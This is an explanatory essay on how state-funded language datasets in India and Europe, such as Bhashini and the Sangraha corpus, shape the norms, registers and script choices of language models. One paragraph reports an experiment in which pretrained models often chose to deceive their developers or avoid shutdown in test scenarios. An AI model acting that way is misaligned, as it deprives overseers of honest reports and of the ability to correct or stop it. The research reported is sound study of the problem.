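# Government-Curated Language Datasets and the Values of AI Models

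## How a language dataset passes norms to a model

A government-curated language dataset is a collection of text, transcribed speech or translations that a public body commissions or funds so that developers can build chatbots, translation tools and voice services in languages with little digital material. India's Bhashini mission is one such programme, and the research group AI4Bharat helps build its data. Public bodies in Europe fund others.

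Most large language models (systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) work worse outside English. They do worst in low-resource languages, which have little usable digital text or speech, regardless of how many people speak them. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) gives Swahili and Burmese as examples and attributes the problem to a shortage of data and to the fact that much of the existing data represents the speakers and their societies badly. Public money can buy more data, but somebody has to decide whose texts to collect, which to throw away and what a good answer looks like. These decisions, called curation, introduce norms, which are ideas about what is true, polite, fit to discuss or properly written.

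### Three stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs the model through a corpus, a large collection of text or transcribed speech, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model to make the token that follows more probable, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$. Nobody marks the text as right or wrong. The model learns grammar and facts from it, and also which statements tend to follow which, such as what adjectives go with the ruling party or whether stories about clever daughters usually end in a degree or a wedding.

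After pretraining, developers train the model on instruction data, which pair requests with example answers. This training raises the probability of the answer $y$ given the request $x$ by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x)$. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, but after this stage it replies. It also picks up the tone and opinions of the example answers, and the way they decline requests.

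Models are trained on far less instruction data than pretraining text. One experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens of web text for the main pretraining run and about 4 billion tokens of instruction data, counting two passes. Yet instruction data can quickly change the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same pretrained models on two popular instruction datasets: WildChat, which records real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of machine-generated tasks and answers. On immigration, training on WildChat raised one model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of that shift in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings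 of the datasets, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat items that the team sampled were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca items were supportive.

Preference data, the last of the three, are judgements of which of two answers is better. One widely used method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

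where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p_0$ the model as it stood before this stage, $\beta$ a constant that the developer sets, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. What matters here is the minus sign in the middle. Training acts on the difference between the two answers, so if both take the same line on immigration and one is merely tidier, the model mostly gets tidier. Bhatia and colleagues found just this with two standard preference datasets, which barely moved the stances that instruction data had set. They then built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. With those, DPO moved a model's stance on immigration by 0.53 towards support, while another common method, PPO, left it where it was.

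It is less clear how much pretraining shapes a model's norms before instruction training begins. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that a pretrained model already leaned the same way on policy questions as its later, fully trained versions. But they could follow only one model family, OLMo 3, through every stage, and its pretraining, instruction and preference data all lean in the same direction, so the comparison cannot show which stage produced the model's lean.

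### What counts as a value

In practice, a model's values are what its answers treat as true, proper, offensive or favourable when the user has not specified a position. This definition applies whether or not a model holds values as a person does. A model shows a value if it praises a party when asked for the date of an election, but not if it writes a party speech on request, because it is then only following an instruction.

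Political stances are the easiest kind to measure. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and excluded factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is. They had the model answer each question five times and a second model label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They defined the model's value on a topic as the average of the labels for that topic. This definition counts neutrality as a position, which seems right given the argument by Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, that a neutral register is itself a standpoint.

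Grammar can also express values. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" must be either honorific or non-honorific, so a model has to choose one even if the user hasn't indicated how much respect the woman deserves. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 Wikipedia articles each in Bengali and Hindi and found honorific forms in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. Among the Hindi articles, those with honorifics outnumbered those without them by 4.5 to 1 when the subject was male and by 2.1 to 1 when the subject was female.

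Defaults about family life work similarly. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models dilemmas on topics such as arranged marriage and filial duty. Their advice to users in India was 0.82 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey answers from India would predict. This figure is rough because the two AI judges that scored the advice agreed only moderately, and the study used a survey question about divorce as a proxy for opinion on arranged marriage.

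A refusal also expresses a value, because it marks a subject as unfit to discuss. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused to answer 60% and about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused.

Training data also affect which variety of language a model uses by default. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) points out that developers train mostly on standard varieties, and later stages of training narrow the range further. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures how far a reply adopts the user's way of writing. For informal English, the score fell from 0.413 in the pretrained model to 0.009 after preference training,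 although the model could still produce dialect features. So preference data that hardly affect a model's politics can still change its register a great deal, which fits the finding that preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style.

### From commission to behaviour

Imagine a ministry that wants a chatbot for farmers in a language with almost no newspapers online. Norms can enter at six points.

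1. **Commission.** The ministry picks the language, the dialect, the subjects and the contractor.
2. **Sources.** The contractor gathers what it can find and may legally use, perhaps gazettes, schoolbooks and scripture.
3. **Filters.** Software discards duplicates, text that looks badly written and text that looks offensive.
4. **Example answers.** Annotators, or another model, write the replies that the chatbot should imitate, including the polite refusals.
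5. **Training.** A developer decides how much of this to mix with text in other languages, how often to repeat it and which existing model to start from.
6. **Behaviour.** A farmer asks about a subsidy, or about a land dispute with the state.

Filtering only removes text, so it cannot add a viewpoint that is missing from the sources. Training the model on example answers can also hide viewpoints that were in the sources. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as building up in layers like these, and they distinguish what the makers intend at each layer from what the system then does. Their example is C4, an English web corpus whose filter was meant to remove harmful text but also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. Tracing such an effect to its origin requires provenance, the record of where each part of a dataset came from.

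### Deliberate, by-product and imported values

The same sentence from a chatbot can have quite different origins, and people who object to it need to know which one applies.

Some of a model's values are chosen deliberately. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Such choices need not involve censorship or a government. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, also makes a choice about values by building models from a corpus that the community governs as its own treasure.

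By-product values come from using whatever text is available. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and reports that in 1,320 of them more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. The corpus relies on these sites because that was the text that existed, not because anyone wanted to give those languages a scriptural outlook. State media can enter a dataset in the same way, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, think that its influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional.

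Imported values come from another country's model or text. A model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, or on translations of them, picks up GPT-3.5's habits along with its fluency. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why training on WildChat makes models so neutral. Synthetic text, which a machine has translated, transliterated or generated, is tempting in a low-resource language because it is cheap to produce. Stanford HAI warns that machine-translated data may be imprecise and fail to reflect the local culture.

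These categories overlap. An imported value is usually also a by-product, since the team wanted fluent answers and got the opinions with them. A ministry that knowingly uses slanted sources because they are convenient is partly making a deliberate choice. The differences still matter because each kind of value needs a different response. Someone who objects to a deliberate value needs to argue with whoever set the rule. For a by-product, the team needs to find other sources, and for an imported value, it needs to examine the model that wrote the examples.

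It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model's refusals come from its training text or from a government mandate. If Chinese training text alone explained the refusals Pan and Xu studied, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general difference in data or engineering would not predict. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the 2023 rules, refused only 10% of the time. These findings suggest that the mandate explains the refusals better, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low rate, and the study is observational.

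### Why scarcity gives a funder leverage

Here is an invented example. A government releases 5 million words of official text: speeches, press notices, school readers. In a language whose corpus holds 10 billion words, the release makes up

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.05\%$$

or one word in 2,000. In a language whose corpus holds 10 million words, the same release makes up half.

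The effort needed to counterbalance official text differs just as much. Lowering the official share to 5% in the small language would take another 90 million words from other sources, nine times as many as the language has now. In the large language the official share is already only 0.05%, and a government would need to publish about 2,000 times as much text to make up half the corpus.

Real corpora can contain very little text in a given language. Of the 1,868 language-script combinations in *FineWeb2*, only 474 have more than a thousand documents. For most of the others, one ministry's archive could contain more text than the entire dataset has for that combination. This could happen without any conspiracy, simply because the government is the only one with a budget for producing text in that language.

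A dataset that supplies half of a model's text in one language may still have little effect on the model's norms. Developers usually train on many languages together, so the dataset may be a small part of the whole, and norms can carry over from English. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* gives the example of YandexGPT, a model for only Russian and English. Russian writing makes up more of its training data than it would in a model for many languages, so its answers may reflect the outlook of that writing more clearly. Subject matter also affects how much a dataset influences norms, since 5 million words of customs tariffs contain fewer opinions than 5 million words of editorials.

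Even a small share of the training data can change a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training tokens, in which AI systems behave well under temptation. The rate at which the pretrained model chose the bad option in test scenarios, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown, fell from 45% to 9%. Unlike ordinary official text, these documents were written to match the situations in the test, with roughly 2,800 for each question. But the effect carried over to questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

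### Content does not settle behaviour

A model often, but not always, shares the slant of the dataset it was trained on. Across eight policy issues, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training documents and those of the models trained on them. But the study covers few issues and only English, and they say that the result is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model.

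Controlled experiments give reasons for caution in predicting a model's final behavior from its pretraining data. Tice and colleagues also pretrained a model with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. At first it chose the bad option 51% of the time, against 45% for the ordinary model. After both models received the same instruction and preference training, it did better than the ordinary model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that more toxic text in pretraining made a model more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove later. A possible explanation is that a model needs a clear internal representation of something before later training can suppress it.

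Fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers when an auditor would find no political content in the dataset. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, mostly in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side.

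A model will not necessarily reproduce a source's defaults, even obvious ones. The six models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested varied their use of honorifics with the language, the task (writing new text or translating from English) and whether the prompt gave a name, rather than simply reproducing Wikipedia's usage.

A claim that a government's dataset changed a model's values needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence comes from comparing two copies of a model, one trained with the dataset and the other with a similar amount of different text in the same language. Both copies then go through the same later training and answer the same questions. If that is too expensive, or the developer will not release the data, researchers can only compare finished models and must guess at the causes of any differences, as Pan and Xu had to.

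## Who commissions the data and which languages are covered

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the National Language Translation Mission, known as Bhashini, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in 2022. The government factsheet *BHASHINI* (Press Information Bureau, 2022) gives its aim as "easy access to the internet and digital services in Indian languages", by voice as well as in writing. To pursue this aim, the ministry has to choose who will supply the data and in which languages.

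MeitY pays research institutes to collect the data. According to LDC-IL (the Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages, an older public body), IIT Madras leads on speech, while IIIT Hyderabad, IIT Bombay and the state computing centre C-DAC lead on machine translation. IIIT Hyderabad also leads on software that reads text from images. AI4Bharat, based at IIT Madras, serves as Bhashini's Data Management Unit, which creates datasets for all these tasks and gathers existing ones. Mitesh Khapra heads both AI4Bharat and the unit. AI4Bharat's *Executive summary* puts the government's grant at 47 crore rupees, or about $6 million, for the two years to March 2024. MeitY also funds COIL-D, a centre at IIT Patna that makes translation data between pairs of Indian languages.

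LDC-IL belongs to the education ministry, not MeitY. Its *About Us* page describes it as a fully government-funded scheme dating from 2007, and it has since released 56 text and speech datasets. MeitY opened its own catalogue, AIKosh, in 2025 under a separate programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Many kinds of contributors list datasets and models there, so an AIKosh entry doesn't show that the state paid for a dataset or chose its contents.

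In the smaller languages, a commission can depend on a handful of people. *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (AI4Bharat, 2022), the unit's first plan, proposed hiring five junior and two senior language experts for each of 22 languages. It named Goa University as the partner for Konkani, Kashmir University for Kashmiri and the Pragyam Foundation, a non-profit, for Bodo. It also warned that the unit might not find enough people who could translate from English into Dogri. If seven people and one partner produce most of the modern Dogri that a model is trained on, the model may well reproduce their spelling and their idea of a polite sentence.

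### Who paid for which dataset

AI4Bharat publishes a lot of work that the government did not fund. It uses Bhashini grants to make datasets and a state supercomputer to train models, but Nilekani Philanthropies and the EkStep Foundation fund its research centre, and Microsoft, Google and Nvidia give it research grants and computing credits. The philanthropic funding also has an indirect connection to government, because both foundations are linked to Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who earlier ran the state's Aadhaar identity scheme.

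The only safe way to identify funders is to check each dataset. AI4Bharat's *IndicVoices* (2025) records that Bhashini funded the IndicVoices dataset, a collection of recorded speech in 22 languages, and that the two foundations added support. It is fair to call that dataset state-funded, with philanthropic help.

Sangraha, AI4Bharat's pretraining corpus of 251 billion tokens, appears to be a philanthropic and corporate project. In *IndicLLMSuite*, Khan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) thank the two foundations for a grant, Google for computing and text recognition, and the Indian start-up Sarvam AI for advice. They name no government funder, although Sangraha comes from a public institute and from the group that manages Bhashini's data. The corpus also includes text from Indian government websites. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of official text that the state didn't pay for, and state-funded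 recordings can include villagers' complaints about the state.

### What the funders say they want

The Data Management Unit's stated mission is "parity with English in AI tech for Indian languages". AI4Bharat added that the unit should preserve the diversity of dialects, accents and scripts as far as feasible. Parity is mostly a technical goal, so a chatbot could answer as well in Telugu as in English and still give a Telugu speaker the same advice it would give someone in Ohio.

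In *Indic LLM Suite*, Khan and Khapra (2024), two of the group's researchers, argue for an "Indian" model rather than a merely "Indic" one, meaning one that covers the country's customs and history as well as its languages. They say its training text should range from news to personal stories and include the ways people address each other, from "Janab" in Lucknow to "Anna" in Chennai. They want the model's understanding to be "broad yet firmly anchored in the Indian ethos".

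This is a deliberate choice of values, in the sense used earlier, but a vague one. "The Indian ethos" implies a single ethos, though the examples given with it vary. It is easy to agree on "Anna" in Chennai but harder to say what the ethos implies about inheritance, since Khasi families in Meghalaya trace descent through the mother and most families elsewhere trace it through the father. Khan and Khapra acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that speech that offends in one region may be normal in another, but they don't say who should decide when regions differ.

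BharatGen, a national model led by IIT Bombay, is described in similar terms. An answer in the Parliament of India presents it as infrastructure for "India's unique socio-cultural context". Project leader Ganesh Ramakrishnan told the magazine Shaastra that sovereign AI should reflect the country's own philosophical traditions and social realities and be more than a translation of somebody else's AI.

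Bhashini has passed part of the commissioning to the public and to India's state governments. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, described the process in IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (December 2026). For languages with no digital data, workers first went into the field and asked people to talk about pictures. Bhashini then ran campaigns for voluntary contributions, which Nag said had been fairly successful. State governments now run their own campaigns, some paid and some unpaid. Bhashini also ties collection to particular uses, such as telephone services and job searches, so that people see a benefit and keep contributing.

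This is a sensible way to get data, but it affects whose language is recorded and what topics it covers. A volunteer campaign draws people who hear about it and like the idea, and a job-search service yields sentences about jobs. Languages also benefit from having a state government behind them. Konkani is the main language of Goa, while Sindhi and Sanskrit are not the main language of any state.

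### The European arrangement

In Europe, the European Union and its member states share the cost. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres coordinated by Charles University in Prague, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The budget is several times AI4Bharat's grant, but it pays for building models while AI4Bharat's pays for data, so the two amounts are a poor measure of relative generosity. The consortium has to produce open models for all of the EU's official languages and some others. At the launch, its members said that working within European regulation would keep the models in line with European values.

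ALT-EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies, is a legal body that a group of EU member states formed with the European Commission's approval in February 2024. It is mandated to pool language data and support large language models, with the stated purpose of protecting Europe's linguistic diversity and cultural richness. The Commission also funds the Common European Language Data Space, a marketplace where publishers, broadcasters and public bodies can share or sell language data on their own terms. The data available there depends on who has text to offer and finds the terms worthwhile, as nobody decides centrally what it should contain.

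"European values" has a firmer meaning than "the Indian ethos" because Article 2 of the EU treaty lists the Union's values: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. The list rules out some behavior, such as a model praising torture. But most of the defaults that worry people concern much smaller matters, and Article 2 won't help an annotator choose between two replies about whether a grandmother should move in with her children.

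Iceland, which is outside the EU, worked with a private laboratory to improve AI support for its language. A state-funded programme that ran from 2019 to 2023 released Icelandic corpora and tools, largely under open licences, so companies anywhere can train on them. After a delegation that included Iceland's president visited OpenAI in 2022, the Icelandic firm Miðeind recruited 40 volunteers to improve GPT-4's Icelandic. They chose the best of several answers and then edited it, which produced both preference data and instruction data. This approach costs a small country far less than building a national model, and its people get support for their language in a product they already use. But Iceland gives up control, because OpenAI decides how much weight the Icelandic examples carry and what other training the model receives.

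### Which languages the mandate selects

Bhashini's data work covers India's 22 scheduled languages, which are listed in the Eighth Schedule of the constitution. The schedule was not designed to identify which languages most need training data. The Constituent Assembly listed 14 languages when it adopted the constitution in 1949. Parliament has since added others by amendment, often after long campaigns by their speakers. It added Konkani, Manipuri and Nepali in 1992, for example, and Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali in 2003.

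AI4Bharat cites the 2011 census, which grouped 1,369 mother tongues into 121 languages. Of these, 22 are scheduled and 99 are left out. The figure of 99 understates what is left out, because 27 languages or varieties outside the schedule have over a million speakers each, and the census groups most of them under Hindi. The largest is Bhojpuri, which about 50 million people named as their mother tongue in 2011 and which the census counted as Hindi. Sanskrit is scheduled, though only about 25,000 people named it.

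There is a reasonable case for covering the 22 languages on the constitutional list. AI4Bharat argues that companies have little commercial interest in many Indian languages, so public money should provide at least a common base, and using the list saves the ministry from arguing over every omission. LDC-IL's *Language resources* calls for work on the hundreds of minor and tribal languages as well. Still, the choice of languages affects a model's values. If a dataset files Bhojpuri under Hindi, or leaves it out, a model trained on it will tend to treat standard Hindi as the proper way to answer someone from Bhojpur.

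The EU similarly distinguishes its 24 official languages from the rest. Catalan has several million speakers but lacks the official status that Maltese has with around half a million, because adding a language requires the agreement of every member state. Projects can go beyond the official list, and Spain pays for models in Catalan, Basque and Galician through its own programme, ALIA. A regional language is in a weaker position if its national government takes little interest in it, much like an Indian language without a state of its own.

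Even among the scheduled languages, the amount of text in Sangraha varies widely. The table gives each language's token count, as reported in *IndicLLMSuite*, and the share that is synthetic. The synthetic text consists of English Wikimedia content machine-translated into 14 languages, plus versions of those translations in Roman letters.

| Language | Tokens (millions) | Synthetic share |
|---|---:|---:|
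| Hindi | 34,544.3 | 28% |
| Bengali | 30,027.5 | 46% |
| Tamil | 17,360.3 | 68% |
| Gujarati | 17,179.4 | 75% |
| Malayalam | 16,408.6 | 80% |
| Telugu | 16,278.7 | 73% |
| Sanskrit | 14,892.3 | 91% |
| Urdu | 14,402.1 | 65% |
| Marathi | 14,295.8 | 76% |
| Kannada | 14,254.5 | 85% |
| Nepali | 12,896.7 | 82% |
| Odia | 12,538.8 | 90% |
| Assamese | 12,006.0 | 97% |
| Punjabi | 11,181.8 | 89% |
| Sindhi | 258.2 | none |
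| Maithili | 14.6 | none |
| Konkani | 10.1 | none |
| Manipuri | 7.4 | none |
| Bodo | 1.5 | none |
| Kashmiri | 0.5 | none |
| Santali | 0.3 | none |
| Dogri | 0.06 | none |

Hindi has about 23,000 times as many tokens as Bodo and more than half a million times as many as Dogri. Based on speaker counts from the 2011 census, Hindi has about 65 tokens per speaker, Bodo has about one, and Dogri has one for every 40 or so speakers. The bottom seven languages together have 34.5 million tokens, a thousandth of Hindi's total. Six of the seven languages that Parliament recognized last, in 1992 and 2003, are among the eight below the gap.

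Synthetic text makes the upper half of the table look more equal than it is. Hindi has about three times as many tokens as Assamese, but about 80 times as many when synthetic text is excluded. In every language above the gap except Hindi and Bengali, most of the corpus began as English Wikimedia pages, which fits poorly with the wish for data anchored in the Indian ethos. Khan and Khapra defend translation as a way to bring in general knowledge that exists mainly in English. That defence is reasonable for chemistry but weaker for articles on marriage or religion, where translation also carries over English-language editors' judgements about what to include.

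Funders have real influence over the languages at the bottom of the table. AI4Bharat planned to collect 100,000 translated sentences for each of the 22 languages. Assuming 15 words a sentence, that is 1.5 million words per language, which would equal about 0.01 per cent of the Hindi text in Sangraha but at least 25 times all the Dogri text. An equal target for every language therefore gives the people who run the plan a great deal of influence over Dogri and almost none over Hindi.

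For speech, the unit's plan set a target of 1,000 hours for better-resourced languages and 500 for those it classed as low-resource. Both targets included 300 hours of new field recordings. They differed because low-resource languages have less existing audio, such as broadcasts, to label.

### Which Konkani?

A mandate may name a language without specifying its script. Konkani is the official language of Goa, and the state's Official Language Act of 1987 defines it as Konkani written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Many Goans, particularly Catholics, write Konkani in Roman letters and call it Romi Konkani. They use it in church, in periodicals and to write *tiatr*, a popular form of musical theatre. Konkani speakers in Karnataka and Kerala have used other scripts.

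Supporters of Romi Konkani, which is written in the Roman script, have long asked for equal legal status. Supporters of the present law reply that a small language needs one standard, and that Devanagari ties Konkani to neighbouring Indian languages. However, the Roman script has organized public support. *Pen prowess in Romi Konknni* (The Navhind Times, 2026) reports on an event where the Dalgado Konknni Akademi, which promotes the script, gave certificates to people who had taken its course in Roman-script spelling.

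The dispute is now relevant to AI as well. Bhashini and the Goa government held a workshop on Konkani and digital services in July 2026 (IANS, *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Bhashini launched a Konkani language model meant to handle both text and speech (The Navhind Times, *Konkani language model launched at Goa AI Tech Conclave*, 2026). By 1 December, the state had begun a pilot campaign called Data Daan, or "data donation". *State launches ‘Data Daan’ drive to refine Konkani AI model* (Patnaik, 2026) describes the campaign's appeal to Konkani-speaking residents, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute and check material.

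It is uncertain which script Data Daan collects. Devanagari is the likely default, because the law defines the official language as Konkani in Devanagari and AI4Bharat's translation model, IndicTrans2, also uses that script for Konkani. The organisers could accept Roman text too, but they might convert it before training. Speech recordings raise the same question, because whoever transcribes them has to choose a script.

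The same Konkani word in Devanagari and in Roman letters (Romi) normally gives a model two unrelated sequences of tokens. A model that has seen only Devanagari Konkani may therefore understand a message in Romi poorly, or answer it in a script the writer can't comfortably read. Software can convert one script to the other, but it doesn't remove the differences in dialect and vocabulary between written Devanagari Konkani and written Romi Konkani. A corpus without Romi sources would contain less of the language used in Catholic parishes and *tiatr* theatre, and a model trained on it would treat the remaining usage as ordinary Konkani.

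The argument for a single script is stronger for a model than for a library. Sangraha has only 10.1 million tokens of Konkani, and splitting it between two scripts would leave even less text for learning each one. But even if a dataset includes both scripts, a developer can convert a copy to one script for training and keep the original, provided the dataset records which script each text came in.

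Other Indian collections show that this is practical. LDC-IL's *Datasets (Linguistic Resources)* names the script in the titles of its Maithili (Tirhuta) and Manipuri (Meetei Mayek) speech corpora. AI4Bharat reports that in Manipur, the IndicVoices team put its written prompts into Roman letters because older participants could not read the local script. Using only the local script would have excluded some of the speakers the team most wanted to record.

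## Choosing the sources

Once a funder has chosen the languages, someone has to find text in them. AI4Bharat's corpus Sangraha is a good case because *IndicLLMSuite* lists its documents by source, and often by state and language. The corpus is also heavily used. Its page on the sharing site Hugging Face, AI4Bharat's *Sangraha*, showed about 8,000 downloads in one month of mid-2026.

Sangraha's verified part contains 64.3 billion tokens from websites, scanned documents and transcribed speech. Its unverified part adds 24.3 billion tokens from older web collections, from which a perplexity filter removed the documents that least resembled the verified text. The remaining 162.7 billion tokens are synthetic.

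### Three grounds for rejecting a website

Websites supply 48.6 billion of the verified tokens. AI4Bharat started with automated searches and existing lists of news sites. It then asked volunteers to find sites about Indian culture, food, health and travel, and took the addresses of large sites from mC4, an older multilingual web corpus. It also included every Indian government website.

Volunteers reviewed the sites that the automated methods had found. They could reject a site on any of three grounds:

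1. Its content was in neither an Indian language nor English.
2. It was an adult, gambling or generally toxic site.
3. Its text had clearly come from a translation machine.

*IndicLLMSuite* reports that 70.3% of the sites were accepted. Many of the others no longer loaded. Its tally of reasons for rejection also includes a "not relevant" category, which the written criteria don't define.

None of the three grounds concerns who owns a site or whether its articles are accurate, so a party newspaper passes as easily as an independent one. Government sites seem to have got in even more easily, since AI4Bharat accepted them as a class. Such thin criteria can fairly be defended. A volunteer can recognise a betting site in seconds but might need days to find out who controls a Telugu news portal, and a rule against political slant would have given the volunteers considerable power over the corpus's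 politics.

### How much of Sangraha is official text

The scanned documents are easier to count than the websites. This is where the PDF pages came from:

| Source | Pages | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet Archive (a non-profit digital library) | 74 million | 90% |
| Miscellaneous | 4.6 million | 6% |
| Parliament and state assemblies | 2.7 million | 3% |
| School textbooks | 359,000 | 0.4% |
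| All India Radio news bulletins | 148,000 | 0.2% |
| eGyanKosh (open-university course material) | 88,000 | 0.1% |
| Government magazines | 46,000 | 0.06% |

The named official and educational sources make up about 3.3 million of the 82 million pages, or 4%. Four-fifths of those 3.3 million pages are records of debates in Parliament and the state assemblies, which include speeches by the opposition. All India Radio, which belongs to the public broadcaster, and the government magazines mostly give the government's own account of events, but they supply only 194,000 pages, about a quarter of 1% of the total. The miscellaneous pages come from "government and public domains", which the paper doesn't break down further. If they were all official, the share would rise from 4% to almost 10%.

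PDFs contribute 14.6 billion tokens to the corpus. If official pages are about as long as the rest, the named official PDFs contain about 0.6 billion tokens, or about 0.25% of the whole corpus.

Government websites are a much bigger unknown, because AI4Bharat gives no token count for them. If they made up 5% of the web text, they would contribute 2.4 billion tokens, four times as many as the named official PDFs. Official text still can't make up most of Sangraha, because all the verified websites and PDFs together, including the novels and the cricket news, are only a quarter of it.

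The speech transcripts are a smaller part still, at 1.2 billion tokens, and most of them come from 276,000 Hindi YouTube videos. They also include *Mann Ki Baat*, the Prime Minister's monthly radio programme, which the government transcribes and translates into 13 Indian languages. Its 89 Hindi episodes are a tiny fraction of the Hindi transcripts. In Odia, the Prime Minister's talks make up 82 of the 85 transcripts whose source AI4Bharat names, and the other three are film subtitles. But Odia has over a billion tokens of verified text from other sources, so the talks hardly matter there, though they could in a language with much less text.

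### Manipuri and the missing library

Manipuri has 7.4 million tokens in Sangraha, all in the verified part. PDFs supply 5.8 million of them, or 78%, while websites supply 0.9 million and speech 0.6 million.

AI4Bharat left out the Internet Archive's PDFs in Manipuri, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili and Sindhi because Google's text-recognition software didn't support those languages. The Internet Archive provided nine-tenths of all PDF pages but none in Manipuri, so the 5.8 million Manipuri tokens must have come from the other sources in the table above.

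The detailed lists narrow this down somewhat. The 14 languages in the radio bulletins don't include Manipuri, and the 13 states in the assembly records don't include Manipur. The only entry clearly tied to Manipur is a set of 70 school textbooks.

Manipur's 70 textbooks probably account for less than half of the 5.8 million tokens of Manipuri PDF text. To supply all of it, each textbook would need to yield about 83,000 tokens. The average textbook in the corpus has 83 pages, so that would be roughly 1,000 tokens a page, while the average PDF page in Sangraha yields fewer than 180. Manipuri words may break into more tokens than Hindi ones, but hardly five times as many. AI4Bharat also processed only 4,315 of the 7,554 textbooks it collected, and some of Manipur's may be in English.

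The rest must come mainly from the magazines, the course material, the miscellaneous documents or the records of the national Parliament. AI4Bharat doesn't break any of these down by language, so a more exact account would be a guess.

Nearly all of the 5.8 million tokens could be official or, at the other extreme, most could come from privately written documents that AI4Bharat filed under "miscellaneous". The published lists are compatible with both, but the sources they name make the first more likely.

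The Manipuri speech is easier to trace because it has only one named source, 65 transcripts of *Mann Ki Baat*. If those transcripts account for all 0.6 million tokens, one politician's broadcasts make up 8% of the Manipuri text in the corpus. The transcripts would average about 9,000 tokens each, which is plausible for a half-hour talk. But some of the tokens may come from another 15,000 speech items that AI4Bharat lists as "others". Some of those items must be in small languages, because Santali has 0.2 million speech tokens and no named source.

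PDFs account for 96% of the verified Sanskrit text, an even larger share than for Manipuri. But Google's software can read Sanskrit, and the Internet Archive supplied some 70,000 Sanskrit PDFs. A model therefore learns Sanskrit largely from a library's collection and Manipuri largely from whatever else was available. This difference results from which languages Google's software could read in 2024, not from a decision by AI4Bharat.

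### English Wikimedia in fourteen languages

In the larger languages, the main outside influence is text translated from English Wikimedia (Wikipedia and its sister projects). It accounts for 162.7 billion of Sangraha's 251.3 billion tokens, or 65%. In Assamese, its share is 97%, and all other sources together supply only 310 million tokens. The Assamese transcripts of *Mann Ki Baat*, the Prime Minister's radio programme, contain at most 0.6 million tokens. Concerns about whose outlook an Assamese model absorbs should take into account that the translated Wikimedia text is nearly 20,000 times as large as these transcripts.

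AI4Bharat's software makes this text by extracting the sentences from each English page, translating each one separately with the model IndicTrans2, and putting the translations back in place of the English. A second program then respells the result word by word in Roman letters, because many Indians type their languages that way. A model trained on all the data is therefore trained on the same encyclopaedia twice, in about 90 billion tokens of translations and about 72 billion tokens of Roman versions.

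Translating one sentence at a time probably affects politeness as well as accuracy. IndicTrans2 translates each sentence without seeing the rest of the article, so it may use honorific forms for a woman in one sentence and plain forms for her in the next. A model trained on billions of such sentences could learn this inconsistency, which comes from the machine translation rather than from Hindi speakers.

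AI4Bharat told volunteers to reject machine-translated websites, then machine-translated most of the corpus itself. These decisions are compatible because AI4Bharat knows what software and source text produced its own translations, while nobody knows this for a junk website. It also keeps its translations in a separate part of the dataset, so a developer who distrusts them can download only the verified part. In Assamese, that leaves 292 million of 12 billion tokens.

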